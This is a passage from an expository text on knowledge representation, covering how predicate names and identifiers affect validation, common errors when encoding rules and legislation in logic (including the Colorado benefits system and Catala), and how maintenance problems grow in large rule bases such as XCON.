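The obvious reply to McDermott is that people need the names to do their work. A clerk can check whether Employee(ana) is true by looking at the payroll, but nobody can check P1(c) without a note of what P1 and c stand for. Ell, Vrandecic and Simperl (2011) argue similarly in *Labels in the web of data* that people need labels to browse data on the web and search it by keyword. Validation depends on names even more because it means comparing the axioms with the world, so removing the names would make a wrong axiom harder to find.

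No knowledge base could pass the strictest form of the test. Adding axioms narrows down the situations that fit, but never to the intended one alone. For example, if we start with a situation in which all the axioms of a medical ontology are true, and replace each organ and patient with a different number while keeping the relations between them, the axioms are still true, but they now describe numbers.

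Yudkowsky's slogan also needs a qualification, because a reader can sometimes recover names that have been removed. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to learn concepts from poker hands without using prior knowledge of poker. They renamed each hand as a train, each card as a car, each suit as a shape and each rank as a load number. When asked what the data described, the model identified them as a well-known puzzle about trains. When the researchers instead gave suit and rank neutral names such as X1 and X2, the model recognised poker immediately, so the misleading names hid the subject better than the meaningless ones. This was a brief check on a famous game, and it doesn't show that a model could recover the subject of an unfamiliar knowledge base.

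McDermott's test is more useful when someone applies it to a single predicate and asks what the axioms contribute. In the five-axiom leave file, Eligible occurs once, in the conclusion of Rule 1. If we rename it G0034, a reader can see that the reasoner can establish that someone has G0034 but can do almost nothing with that result. The axioms don't establish that the person may stay away from work, for how long, or that the job will still be there afterwards. The employer may need no more than this, but anyone who thought the program understood eligibility can now see how little information it contains about it.

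Neutral names may also help with Bo. A reader who learns P5(b) and is asked whether b has P2 cannot rely on what staff handbooks usually mean. Some readers would still wrongly answer no, since many people deny the antecedent even in abstract sentences. The test does not show whether Rule 1 is true or whether Eligible was a good name.

### How much information names carry

*Are Names Meaningful?* (de Rooij, Beek and colleagues, 2016) measured how much names reveal in practice on the Semantic Web, a large body of data that many organisations publish in a shared logical format. Each statement links a subject to an object through a predicate. The identifiers resemble web addresses and are formally arbitrary.

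The paper illustrates this with two tiny datasets that differ only in the names they use. In one, an item has the type Tent and a shop sells it. In the other, the names are strings such as "jufn1024". The first dataset could describe a dinosaur walking through a shallow lake just as well as a tent for sale, though most readers would take it to be about a tent.

The researchers asked whether the name of an item helps to predict what the data state about it, meaning either the classes it belongs to or the properties it has. If X is the name and Y is this description, the quantity of interest is their mutual information:

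I(X;Y) = E[log P(X,Y) − log(P(X)·P(Y))]

Here E is the expected value, and the result is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. It is zero if names and descriptions are independent.

To keep the test manageable, they compared two ways of encoding the descriptions, one that ignores the names and one that groups items whose names begin alike and uses the descriptions already seen in a group to predict the next. If shop71, shop72 and shop73 are all stores, the second method soon needs very few bits to record that shop74 is also a store. If names carried no information, the chance that the second method would save k bits or more would be at most 2⁻ᵏ, which for 30 bits is less than one in a billion.

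The test covered 544,504 datasets, the largest with 129,870 statements. For datasets with hundreds of statements or more, it usually rejected the hypothesis that names carry no information. In many datasets with more than 1,000 statements, the names predicted over half of the information in the descriptions, and sometimes almost all of it.

This is strong evidence that people don't choose names at random, but weaker evidence that the names are readable. The test covered the subjects of statements rather than the predicates. Because it relies on shared beginnings, it would give the same result if every shop's identifier began with "x7" and every person's with "q2". It also compares names with the statements in the data, which may be wrong. If someone consistently named dinosaurs "tent" and gave them the type Tent, the test would count the names as highly informative.

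### Comparing names with definitions

Names usually fit the formal content, so a name that doesn't fit is worth checking. The name and the definition each record what the author meant. If the author forgets a condition or picks the wrong parent class, the name usually still reflects the intended meaning, and a reader can notice the mistake by comparing the two. The mistake in the Ineligible rule is easy to catch this way because the rule lists qualifications but concludes "Ineligible".

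Agrawal (2018) partly automated such a comparison for SNOMED CT, the terminology for health records, in *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*. Agrawal assumed that concepts with similar names should have similar definitions. A program searched the 57,805 medical procedures for names of at least five words, leaving out words such as "the", and grouped procedures whose names or synonyms differed by a single word. The 13,202 resulting groups covered 36% of the procedures. In 73% of the groups, at least one procedure differed from the others in its number of parents, attributes or attribute groups.

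One auditor examined 50 of these mismatched groups, chosen at random from those with up to four members. The auditor found errors or omissions in 29 of the groups and in 42 of their 146 procedures. One pair was the first and second stages of an operation to repair an omphalocele, a defect in a baby's abdominal wall. The first stage had the parent "First stage of staged operation", but the second had no corresponding parent. A hospital searching its records for later stages of staged operations would miss patients who had the second stage of this repair.

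The auditor looked only at groups that the program had flagged, so the 29% of procedures with errors is not an estimate for SNOMED CT as a whole. For the same reason, it is unclear how much better flagging is at finding errors than choosing procedures at random. The auditor found nothing wrong in 21 of the 50 groups, which is unsurprising, since a difference of one word can justify a different definition. For example, the program paired a surgical biopsy with a non-surgical one.

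Comparisons of this kind miss mistakes that both sides share. If both stages of the omphalocele repair had lacked their parent, the numbers would have matched and the program would have passed the pair. A name and a definition written by the same author can also share a mistake. If the author misremembers the handbook's "at least 12 months" as "more than 12 months", the name Over12Months will match its definition, and a reader can find the error only by checking the handbook.

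### Identifiers without meaning

Many large knowledge bases separate a symbol from its name. In SNOMED CT, the number 40742006 is the symbol for one operation that fuses joints in the foot. The English name is a label attached to that number, so people read the label while the reasoner uses the number.

The main reason for this practice is that names go out of date. Suppose the employer cuts the qualifying period to six months. The name Over12Months would then mislead readers, but changing it would break every other file and program that uses it. With an identifier such as L0047, the employer only has to change the label. De Rooij and colleagues cite advice against putting "too much meaning" into web identifiers, especially details that may change, such as "draft" or "private". They also cite guidelines that recommend short, easily remembered identifiers, so practice is divided.

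The drawback is that nothing in the logic ties a label to its definition, and the two can drift apart. One editor may reword the label of L0047 to make it clearer and shift its meaning slightly. Another may change the definition and forget the label. A test that compares the reasoner's conclusions with expected ones can catch a changed definition. It cannot catch a changed label, because the entailments stay exactly as they were. Meanwhile, clerks who pick symbols by their labels start to enter facts under the wrong one. (In Amazon's tool, a language model depends on such text too, since it matches sentences to variables by their descriptions.)

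In GPTKB, a knowledge base generated by a language model, a single predicate can have several labels with different meanings. GPTKB's page *socialConnotation* gives that word as the standard label for predicate P41832, although it accounts for only 2 of the 27 recorded occurrences. Another 20 are "socialSignificance", 4 are "socialStatusConnotation" and 1 is "semanticNuance". An election has social significance, but that is hardly one of its connotations, so a statement that is true under one label may be false under another.

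The page also has a one-sentence description, which a language model wrote after seeing only the predicate's name and an instruction. A description written this way will probably match the name no matter how people or programs use the predicate, so a match is no evidence that either the name or the description is right.

### Naming predicates that a program invented

Some predicates start out with no meaningful name at all. A program for inductive logic programming may need a concept that its vocabulary lacks, in which case it can create a predicate, a step that researchers call predicate invention. A program that knows only "mother" and "father" might learn the idea of a grandparent like this:

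∀x∀y(Mother(x, y) → inv(x, y))

∀x∀y(Father(x, y) → inv(x, y))

∀x∀y∀z(inv(x, z) ∧ inv(z, y) → Grandparent(x, y))

A reader can fairly easily see that inv means "parent". Inventing this predicate also shortens the program, which would otherwise need four rules for grandparents, one for each combination of mother and father. But a theory with dozens of such predicates is harder to understand. Ute Schmid, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested how well people understood learned programs with and without predicate invention. They found that comprehension depended on both the program's complexity and whether it contained anonymous predicates. Predicate invention can therefore shorten a program and still leave it hard to read.

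In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tried to get the missing names from language models. They wrote small sets of rules about subjects such as family relations and arithmetic, and replaced some of the names with placeholders. Seven models each suggested names three times and then chose among their own suggestions. Four of the models scored the names, giving 1 point for a precise name, 0.5 for a correct but too general one, and 0 for a wrong one. Fourteen people scored most of the same names in the same way.

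The stronger models did well on familiar material. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Command R+ named every family relation correctly, while Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, named only two, and the two Falcon models named none. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer errors.

Some of the errors would be hard for a reader to spot. One arithmetic predicate meant "is a divisor of", as in "3 is a divisor of 12". Most models named it "divisible", which reverses the relation. Command R+ produced the correct name, and the human judges chose it, but the judging models chose the reversed one. If someone adopted the reversed name, every derivation would remain valid, but readers would understand each result backwards.

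Another rule computed the least common multiple of two numbers by multiplying them and dividing the product by their greatest common divisor. For the hidden predicate "multiply", the judging models preferred the name "findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate". The human judges were again right to disagree, because that name describes the purpose of the step in this one rule, and someone who needed multiplication elsewhere would not recognise the predicate.

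However, people were not always reliable. Eight of the fourteen gave "ancestor" full or half marks as a name for the parent relation. With that name, the grandparent rule would read "an ancestor of an ancestor is a grandparent", which would count great-grandparents as grandparents.

The researchers also hid the names of 24 predicates in rules from a chemical dataset about which compounds cause mutations. They could not tell whether the names GPT-4o and o3-mini suggested were meaningful, and concluded that a specialist would have to decide. They call this part unsuccessful, but add that the case was unrealistically hard because they had hidden nearly all the names. The results on the easier rules may also overstate the models' ability, because the models could have seen similar rules in training.

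In *ADVENT*, the system that learned poker hands disguised as trains, a language model invents and names each predicate. Prolog runs each definition on examples, and the model revises the definition based on the results. Across nine concepts and seven models, the system found the correct rule in 58% of trials without checking, in 73% when the model criticised its own work, and in 80% when Prolog tested the definitions.

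Prolog checks a predicate's definition but not its name. If the model invented a predicate for cards of the same colour and consistently called it "same_rank", every example would give the same result as it would under an accurate name. The name matters later because the system stores invented predicates, and the model uses their names and definitions to choose which to reuse. Reuse contributes a good deal to success, which fell from 80% to 67% when Yu and colleagues removed the store. A misnamed predicate could therefore mislead the model in a later task, even though it had passed every Prolog check.

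## How encoding choices produce wrong conclusions from plausible statements

Someone encoding a sentence in logic can choose the right predicates and still write a formula with a different meaning, often because of one wrong symbol or one missing statement. Alan Rector, Nick Drummond and colleagues described many such errors in *OWL Pizzas* (2004), which draws on more than a dozen courses and workshops where they used pizza examples to teach description logic to beginners. They advised students to paraphrase each formula in pedantic English, because natural paraphrases tend to hide mistakes.

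### An "and" where the rule needs an arrow

Suppose the person who encodes Rule 1 of the parental-leave example joins everything with "and":

∀x(Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ Over12Months(x) ∧ Eligible(x))

The formula contains no condition, so it implies that everything in the domain, including the head office if the file has a constant for it, is a full-time employee with over 12 months' service and is eligible for leave. Someone skimming the file will probably still read it as the handbook sentence, because the predicates appear in the same order as before.

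With the original three facts and Rule 2, the reasoner still derives that Ana is eligible and that she is not a contractor. It can now also derive that nobody is a contractor, which causes no contradiction because the file lists no contractors. Then the employer hires Cal for three days a week, and a clerk enters Employee(cal) and PartTime(cal). The reasoner concludes that Cal is full-time and eligible. This still causes no contradiction, because no axiom prevents someone from being both full-time and part-time.

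The contradiction appears when the clerk adds Contractor(bo). Rule 2 yields ¬Employee(bo), and the faulty rule yields Employee(bo). Deleting any one of the three axioms involved (the faulty rule, Rule 2 or the new fact) makes the file consistent again. A clerk in a hurry may well delete the new fact, even though it is true, and the file will still imply that everyone is eligible for leave. If the clerk deletes Rule 2 instead, the file will imply that Bo is both a contractor and an eligible employee.

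The error stayed hidden for so long because a contradiction needs a negative statement. Suppose a knowledge base contains only positive facts and rules with positive conclusions. If every predicate is true of everything, then all the facts are true, and so are all the rules, because their conclusions are true. The knowledge base therefore has a model and cannot be inconsistent, however badly it describes the employer. Rule 2 was the only negative axiom in the leave file, and it did not expose the faulty rule until someone entered a contractor.

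Whether the wrong formula is stronger or weaker than the intended one also affects which tests reveal the error. The version with "and" is stronger because it entails Rule 1, but Rule 1 does not entail it. Everything that should follow from the file still follows, so a tester who checks only for expected conclusions will find nothing wrong. The error may be exposed by a contradiction, as it was here, or by a test for something that should not follow, such as Eligible(cal).

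By contrast, when a formula is too weak, every model of the intended knowledge base is also a model of the encoded one, so the encoded one is consistent if the intended one is. A consistency check therefore cannot find the error. A tester can find it only by noticing that an expected conclusion is missing.

### Five formulas that read well

The following sentences could all appear in the employer's handbook. Each wrong formula uses the same predicates as the right one.

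| Sentence | Intended formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Some employee is a trained first-aider. | ∃x(Employee(x) ∧ FirstAider(x)) | ∃x(Employee(x) → FirstAider(x)) |
| Only employees may enter the archive. | ∀x(MayEnter(x) → Employee(x)) | ∀x(Employee(x) → MayEnter(x)) |
| Managers may approve the leave of the people they manage. | ∀x∀y(Manages(x, y) → MayApprove(x, y)) | ∀x∀y(Manages(x, y) → MayApprove(y, x)) |
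| Every employee has a manager. | ∀x(Employee(x) → ∃y Manages(y, x)) | ∃y∀x(Employee(x) → Manages(y, x)) |
| A crew with members may use the crane if all of them hold a licence. | ∀x(Crew(x) ∧ ∃y Member(y, x) ∧ ∀y(Member(y, x) → Licensed(y)) → MayUseCrane(x)) | ∀x(Crew(x) ∧ ∀y(Member(y, x) → Licensed(y)) → MayUseCrane(x)) |

The first-aid formula has the opposite error from the faulty Rule 1, an arrow where there should be an "and". "Every" usually goes with an arrow and "some" with an "and", but an encoder who has just learned to write the arrow may use it for both. "If x is an employee, x is a first-aider" is true of anyone who is not an employee, so a file containing Rule 2 and Contractor(bo) already entails the wrong formula. Adding the formula as an axiom therefore does no harm, but using it as a query can mislead. An employer who asks whether any employee has first-aid training will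 get the answer "yes" because of Bo, even if nobody in the building has any. The formula is too weak to cause a contradiction, but a reasoner can flag that it already follows from the other axioms.

The wrong formula for the archive rule follows the word order of the English sentence, in which "employees" comes before "may enter". It implies that every employee may enter, which does not follow from the handbook, and it does not exclude Bo. In the studies that Sakama reviewed, people treated "if" as "only if" when a rule granted permission. Readers who do the same may think that an implication in either direction also expresses the other. The wrong formula would produce a contradiction if the file named an employee who is barred from the archive.

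The rule about approving leave is wrong because two of its variables are swapped. If Ana manages Cal, the reasoner concludes that Cal may approve Ana's leave. To notice the error, a reader has to know which place in MayApprove belongs to the approver, and authors usually record that in a comment, if at all. Axioms can catch some swaps. A swap in WorksIn(ana, finance) would put a department where a person belongs, and an axiom stating that no department is a person can help detect it. Such an axiom doesn't help with MayApprove, because both places hold people.

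The two formulas about managers differ only in the order of the quantifiers. The intended one allows a different manager for each employee, while the wrong one requires one person to manage every employee. The English sentence "there is a manager for every employee" can mean either. The wrong formula implies the intended one, so it passes any test for expected conclusions. It would cause a contradiction if the file also stated that every manager is an employee and that nobody manages themselves, because the person who manages every employee would then manage themselves.

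The wrong crane rule lets a crew use the crane after all its members have resigned, just as "manages only Contractor" is true of someone who manages nobody. The rule also fails in the cases it was written for. If the file lists two licensed members, the reasoner does not conclude that the crew may use the crane, because under the open-world assumption there may be a third member whom nobody entered. *OWL Pizzas* gives the example of a margherita with mozzarella and tomato, which a reasoner will not classify as vegetarian until someone adds that it has no other toppings. Rector and his colleagues found that beginners also tended to write "only" where they needed "some".

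### Axioms that are missing or do more than the author meant

Beginners also assumed that classes with different names have no members in common. In OWL, two classes may overlap unless an axiom makes them disjoint, which is why Cal could be both part-time and full-time. A missing disjointness axiom is hard to notice because it leaves no wrong line in the file. It also makes other errors harder to find, since these axioms supply much of the negative information that leads to contradictions. Making 20 job categories mutually exclusive means covering 190 pairs, though OWL allows an author to list all 20 in one statement.

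Declarations about what a relation connects can surprise people who are used to databases. If a database designer requires the first column of a WorksIn table to refer to the table of employees, the program rejects an entry for anyone else. An OWL author might try to get the same protection by declaring Employee the domain of WorksIn. But that declaration is an axiom like any other:

∀x∀y(WorksIn(x, y) → Employee(x))

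Suppose Dee is an agency cleaner, and the clerk enters WorksIn(dee, finance). The reasoner infers that Dee is an employee. If the file also records that she is full-time and has worked there for two years, it infers that she is eligible for leave. A range declaration works the same way on the second argument, so if the clerk entered WorksIn(ana, leeds) by mistake, the reasoner would infer that Leeds is a department. Domain and range declarations act as checks only when another axiom contradicts the inference, but the words sound like limits, and readers take them for checks on what a clerk can enter. If the file contained Contractor(dee), for example, inferring that Dee is an employee would produce an inconsistency under Rule 2.

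### Choosing what a symbol stands for

Some errors arise before the encoder writes any rule, such as treating a class as one individual. To express that managers are employees, the encoder needs a rule about all managers, ∀x(Manager(x) → Employee(x)). Someone may write Employee(manager) instead, which looks like shorthand for that rule but means only that an individual called "manager" is an employee. Nothing contradicts this line, but the fact Manager(ana) no longer makes Ana an employee. OWL 2 permits the same name for a class and an individual, and under its standard logical semantics a reasoner treats the two uses as unrelated.

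Compound predicates cause a similar loss. If a clerk enters FullTimeEmployee(ana), a reader sees both conditions in the name. But Rule 1 requires Employee(ana) and FullTime(ana), so Ana's eligibility no longer follows unless another axiom connects them to the compound predicate. In a related but more complex case, SNOMED CT's encoding of body parts implied that amputation of a finger was a kind of amputation of a hand.

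A compound is simpler, and nothing is lost if no rule ever uses its parts separately. But the encoder has to guess which distinctions future cases will need.

### Three people encode the Copyright Act

For example, section 40 of Australia's Copyright Act permits fair dealing with a work "for the purpose of research or study". In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), one encoder turned this phrase into a single term, researchOrStudy, while another wrote separate terms for research and study. Both encodings fit the text. But an Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the combined term risks departing from the law as the courts apply it.

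The example comes from an experiment in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants who already worked together on encoding legislation. They used Turnip, a language whose rules can have exceptions and can mark a conclusion as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In the first week, they worked alone for up to 7.5 hours on four sections about fair dealing. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on the main terms, then separately encoded three other sections.

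For each pair of encoders, a program divided the number of items their files shared by the average number of items in the two files. Witt and colleagues then repeated the comparison after cleaning the files, for instance by making the capitalisation and tense of names uniform.

| Average similarity between two encoders | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
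| Terms, after cleaning | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 17% | 39% |

The figures overstate the disagreement. The comparison is based on the text, so it counts two names for the same idea as different. It does the same with equivalent ways of writing a rule, such as expressing "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. The change between the weeks is also hard to interpret, because there were only three people and the sections were different each week. Even high similarity wouldn't show that the encodings are accurate, since encoders who agree on a bad term will all use it.

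Some of the differences do affect meaning. Section 40 lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two encoders made considering them an obligation, but the third wrote them as ordinary statements, which loses the force of "shall". In the rules as the article prints them, only one encoder includes how much of the work was copied. Another encoder's rule has a label referring to paragraphs (a) to (e) but covers only four of the five matters. The missing one may be in a separate rule, but a reader who trusted the label would not look for it.

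Another pair of rules shows how two reasonable encodings can give different results when information is missing. Under section 31, the owner of copyright in a literary work other than a computer program has an exclusive right to rent it out in certain recordings. One encoder made "not a computer program" a condition of the rule. Another wrote a general rule granting the right for literary works and a stronger rule denying it for computer programs. Witt and colleagues call both technically sound and find the first more straightforward. But by their account of the logic, a rule applies only when all its conditions are established. If nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program, the first encoding should yield no conclusion and the second should grant the right. An encoder who chose between them for neatness would therefore also be deciding how the system handles missing information.

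### Fifteen teams encode a bankruptcy statute

The copyright encoders all had legal training, but programmers often encode law without any. A common suggestion is to add a lawyer to the team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 19 computer scientists and 6 law students. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. After a warm-up task, each of the 15 teams had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web questionnaire. The teams wrote ordinary programs rather than knowledge bases, but they too had to turn sentences into rules.

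The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, child support and similar obligations, and certain educational debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts all agree that each debt must be judged separately, so a person may have to keep paying child support while a court cancels their medical bills. The researchers therefore treated this part of the law as having a right answer and tested every tool with imaginary debtors who had several types of debt.

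Only two of the 15 tools handled all the types correctly. One came from the six teams that included a law student, and the other from the nine that didn't. The sample is too small to compare the two groups' success rates, but it provides no evidence that adding a legal expert is enough.

Several errors resemble those in the catalogue above. Some teams concluded that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, treating a property of the debt as a property of the debtor. Others applied the hardship exception for educational debts to fraud as well, so a fraudster could escape repayment by enrolling in a course. One pair thought this seemed wrong but decided that the text required it. Another programmer had remarked, "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple," but the programmer's tool turned out to be faulty.

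In the mixed teams, the law students made no false statements when they discussed the law directly. The errors arose as the teams turned the rules into a program. Most of the students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, and these often didn't specify what should happen after a "yes" or when someone had two types of debt. The programmers filled the gaps or changed the design, and in half of the teams the law student took no part in testing.

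"Undue hardship" has no single agreed test, but none of the teams without a law student recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six repeated it to the user, two took a definition from disability law, and one left it out and treated all student debt as permanent. The law students knew the courts' tests, but five of their six teams made the tests stricter so that a computer could apply them. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it.

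Participants did not recognise the errors in their own tools. Asked whether court clerks could use a tool's output as the official outcome of a case, 15 of the 19 computer scientists said yes, as did none of the six law students. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects, because the participants were mostly students working to a short deadline. They think the conditions were closer to those of hackathons and non-profit projects.

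### The Colorado benefits system

A large budget and a long timetable don't guarantee correct rules either. In September 2004, Colorado began using a new computer system, the Colorado Benefits Management System, to decide who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Its rules were in decision tables, which match combinations of conditions to outcomes. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007.

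Her count relies on the system's release notes, which described corrections to the decision tables. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to a Colorado statute. Other errors gave people benefits wrongly, such as food stamps for students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The count doesn't give an error rate without the total number of rules, but Citron says the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

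Most of these rules would look plausible to someone reading the tables, since benefit programmes have many income limits. A consistency check would not have helped much, because an extra condition makes a rule weaker. In a system that refuses whatever it cannot approve, a weaker rule produces more refusals rather than a contradiction.

People discovered the errors mainly through their effects. Those who had lost benefits or waited too long for them brought a class action. Newspapers reported individual cases, and state auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food-stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Citron writes that the scale of the failure and the litigation forced officials to find and repair the faulty rules. The *Denver Post* described the problem for cancer patients in May 2005, but the correction did not appear until the release notes of March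 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result.

Caseworkers reviewed the system's decisions before issuing them and could have objected. Citron attributes their failure to stop the errors to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. The contractor had not tested whether the rules matched the policy, and the state had tried the system in a few counties for only 20 days before extending it statewide.

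Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Wrong rules may not account for all of that sum. The state still uses the system to decide eligibility, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025).

### Keeping each rule beside its legal text

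People who work on encoding law have responded to failures like these by changing how they write the rules. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) note in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that the field used to treat the task as largely literal translation, and that recent research questions this. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) proposes a programming language of the same name, designed for tax and benefits law. A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with each paragraph followed directly by its code. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer watches, explains and reviews.

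This works only if an encoded rule can follow the structure of its paragraph in the statute, which ordinary logic makes difficult. Statutes usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later. The American tax provision that Merigoux and colleagues use as their example lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another denies the exclusion to anyone who has used it in the past two years.

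Imagine that paragraph 1 of the employer's handbook contains Rule 1, and that paragraph 7 excludes people who have handed in their notice. In ordinary logic, the encoder has to change Rule 1:

∀x(Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ Over12Months(x) ∧ ¬OnNotice(x) → Eligible(x))

A lawyer who compares this with paragraph 1 will find that it adds a condition. Under the open-world assumption, Ana can have her leave only if the file also establishes that she has not given notice. Catala uses a form of default logic, in which a general rule applies unless an exception does, so the code beside paragraph 1 can stay as it was and the exception goes beside paragraph 7. Before writing any rules, the programmer also has to list the people, dates and quantities involved, including those that the statute leaves implicit.

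The proposal addresses a problem that Merigoux and colleagues found when they interviewed staff at a French administration. Lawyers there wrote a specification in ordinary language, and programmers turned it into code, often without going back to the statute. The specification was frequently unclear, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. Escher's mixed teams had similar trouble with their outlines and flowcharts.

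There is some evidence that writing rules this way exposes mistakes. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits, which involve 27 articles of the Social Security Code, and compared the results with the state's official simulator. They found no differences in their test cases, but when they inspected the simulator's source code, they saw that it applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, where the law has no such cap. The simulator's developers then corrected it. This was a real error in a system people used, but one discovery by the language's designers does not show that other careful methods would have missed it.

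The evidence about readers is weaker. Eighteen law students with no programming experience attended a two-hour video session about Catala and the American tax provision. They had 10 minutes to read the code and then 15 minutes to ask questions. The researchers had planted an error in the code by replacing "less than or equal to" with "greater than or equal to". At the end, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, including two who had spotted the error.

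Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging, given how short the students' introduction was. It is also rather alarming, because five students were willing to certify code with a reversed comparison while the relevant law was in front of them. Their answers are hard to interpret, because the students were French and did not know American tax law, and the question asked about certification and mistakes at once. The study had no group that read the code without the text beside it, and Merigoux and colleagues acknowledge that it lacked scientific rigour.

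Placing the text beside the rule should help most with mismatches between the two, such as an income limit that the statute does not contain. It is less likely to reveal a missing disjointness axiom, because statutes rarely state that a part-time employee is not full-time. The method is also slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of the American provision, although that part contains the provision's core and its most common exceptions.

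The best evidence for writing rules together may come from the one mixed team in the bankruptcy experiment whose tool worked. The law student read court decisions aloud, and the programmer asked questions that led them to refine the design. The student also learned enough about the code to write the final instructions as nested "if" and "else if" statements. The successful team without a law student made progress in a similar way, when one partner doubted the other's reading of the statute and looked it up.

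## What changes as a knowledge base grows

The parental-leave file is short enough for someone to work through every way its axioms interact, but nobody can do that with several thousand axioms. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules in XCON, the program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. Those rules form about 19 million pairs, and a conclusion can depend on many more than two rules. Most pairs never interact, but a reader has to find out which ones do.

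### Conclusions that depend on distant axioms

Suppose other departments start to use the leave file and add rules of their own. Everyone eligible for leave has a permanent post, everyone with a permanent post has a desk, and everyone with a desk is on the evacuation list:

∀x(Eligible(x) → PermanentPost(x))

∀x(PermanentPost(x) → HasDesk(x))

∀x(HasDesk(x) → OnEvacuationList(x))

Later, someone in payroll adds ∀x(Apprentice(x) → FullTime(x)). Apprentices who are employees with over 12 months' service now meet all the conditions of Rule 1, so they are eligible for leave. Three inference steps later, they are on the evacuation list. The fire officer who maintains that list has no reason to read a rule about apprentices, which shares no predicate with the evacuation rule.

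Inferences can also run backward through a chain of rules. Eve works from home, so a clerk in the facilities office enters ¬HasDesk(eve), thinking the entry is only about furniture. By modus tollens, it implies that Eve has no permanent post, and by modus tollens again, that she is not eligible for parental leave.

If the file also records that Eve is an apprentice and an employee with over 12 months' service, it is now inconsistent. The contradiction involves eight axioms: the four facts about Eve, the rule about apprentices, Rule 1, and the two rules that lead from eligibility to having a desk. Any seven of these axioms are consistent, so a reader who checked every set of up to seven axioms in the file would find nothing wrong. Longer chains of rules can produce contradictions that involve 20 or 200 axioms.

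### Additions that remove conclusions

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. If a knowledge base K entails a statement φ, then φ is true in every model of K. Any model of a larger knowledge base that contains K is also a model of K, because it makes all of K's axioms true. So φ is true in every model of the larger knowledge base, which therefore still entails φ.

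The three-step proof that Ana is eligible therefore still works however many axioms the employer adds. The additions may let the reasoner prove the opposite as well, but nobody has to read them to check the original proof. The drawback is that adding an exception can't correct a wrong conclusion, so someone has to change or delete an axiom that led to it.

Many working systems, including closed-world reasoners and languages based on default logic such as Catala, are not monotonic. To check a conclusion in such a system, a reader has to know that no exception applies, and an exception could be anywhere in the file.

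Other systems run their rules like a program, so the order of execution matters. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) describes CLASP, in which a rule names an operation and separate "methods" specify how to carry it out in different situations. For example, one rule displays a car's status whenever the driver's door is open. One method for this operation shows a warning if a tyre is low, and another does so if the brake fluid is low.

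If a car's tyre pressure and brake fluid are both low, the warnings the driver sees depend on how CLASP chooses between methods. The programmer can tell it to run every method that applies, as Yen and colleagues do. By default, though, CLASP follows any stated preferences, then discards methods that are more general than another candidate, then runs whichever remaining method was defined last. Neither warning method is more general than the other, so unless the programmer has stated a preference, only the later one runs. A programmer who wrote the brake-fluid method after the tyre method would therefore turn off the tyre warning for cars with both faults, without editing the tyre method.

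### XCON

XCON took a customer's order, added or replaced components until the order was workable, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. Neumann (1988) reports in *Configuration Expert Systems* that its database held about 20,000 parts and that its rules had about six conditions on average. He paraphrases one rule in English. It applies when XCON is assigning a power supply, a certain kind of module is in a known position in the cabinet, the cabinet has room for a power supply, none is available, and the voltage and frequency are known. XCON then finds a suitable power supply and adds it to the order.

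Anyone can read that rule, but whether "none is available" is true depends on what XCON has done so far. If another rule has already left a power supply free, this rule does nothing. If the other rule runs afterwards instead, the customer may pay for a part that the computer doesn't need.

OPS5, the language of XCON's rules, gives programmers no direct way to specify a sequence of steps. It repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions are met, picks one and carries it out. Digital's programmers imposed an order through "contexts", which are conditions that name the current subtask, such as assigning a power supply. (They are unrelated to the contexts in Cyc, described below.) In a trace that Neumann reproduces, XCON entered the power-supply subtask six times in 200 cycles. The method worked well in that XCON rarely had to undo a decision.

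When several rules were ready at once, OPS5's built-in ordering favoured rules that matched more recent data, then rules with more conditions. A maintainer who added a condition to narrow a rule could therefore also make it run before other rules that were ready.

XCON took seven years to reach 6,200 rules, and according to Soloway and colleagues about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites an estimate from Digital that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. Judith Bachant was involved in both estimates, so they are hardly independent. The rate also depends less on the size of the rule base than on Digital's business, since new products need new rules.

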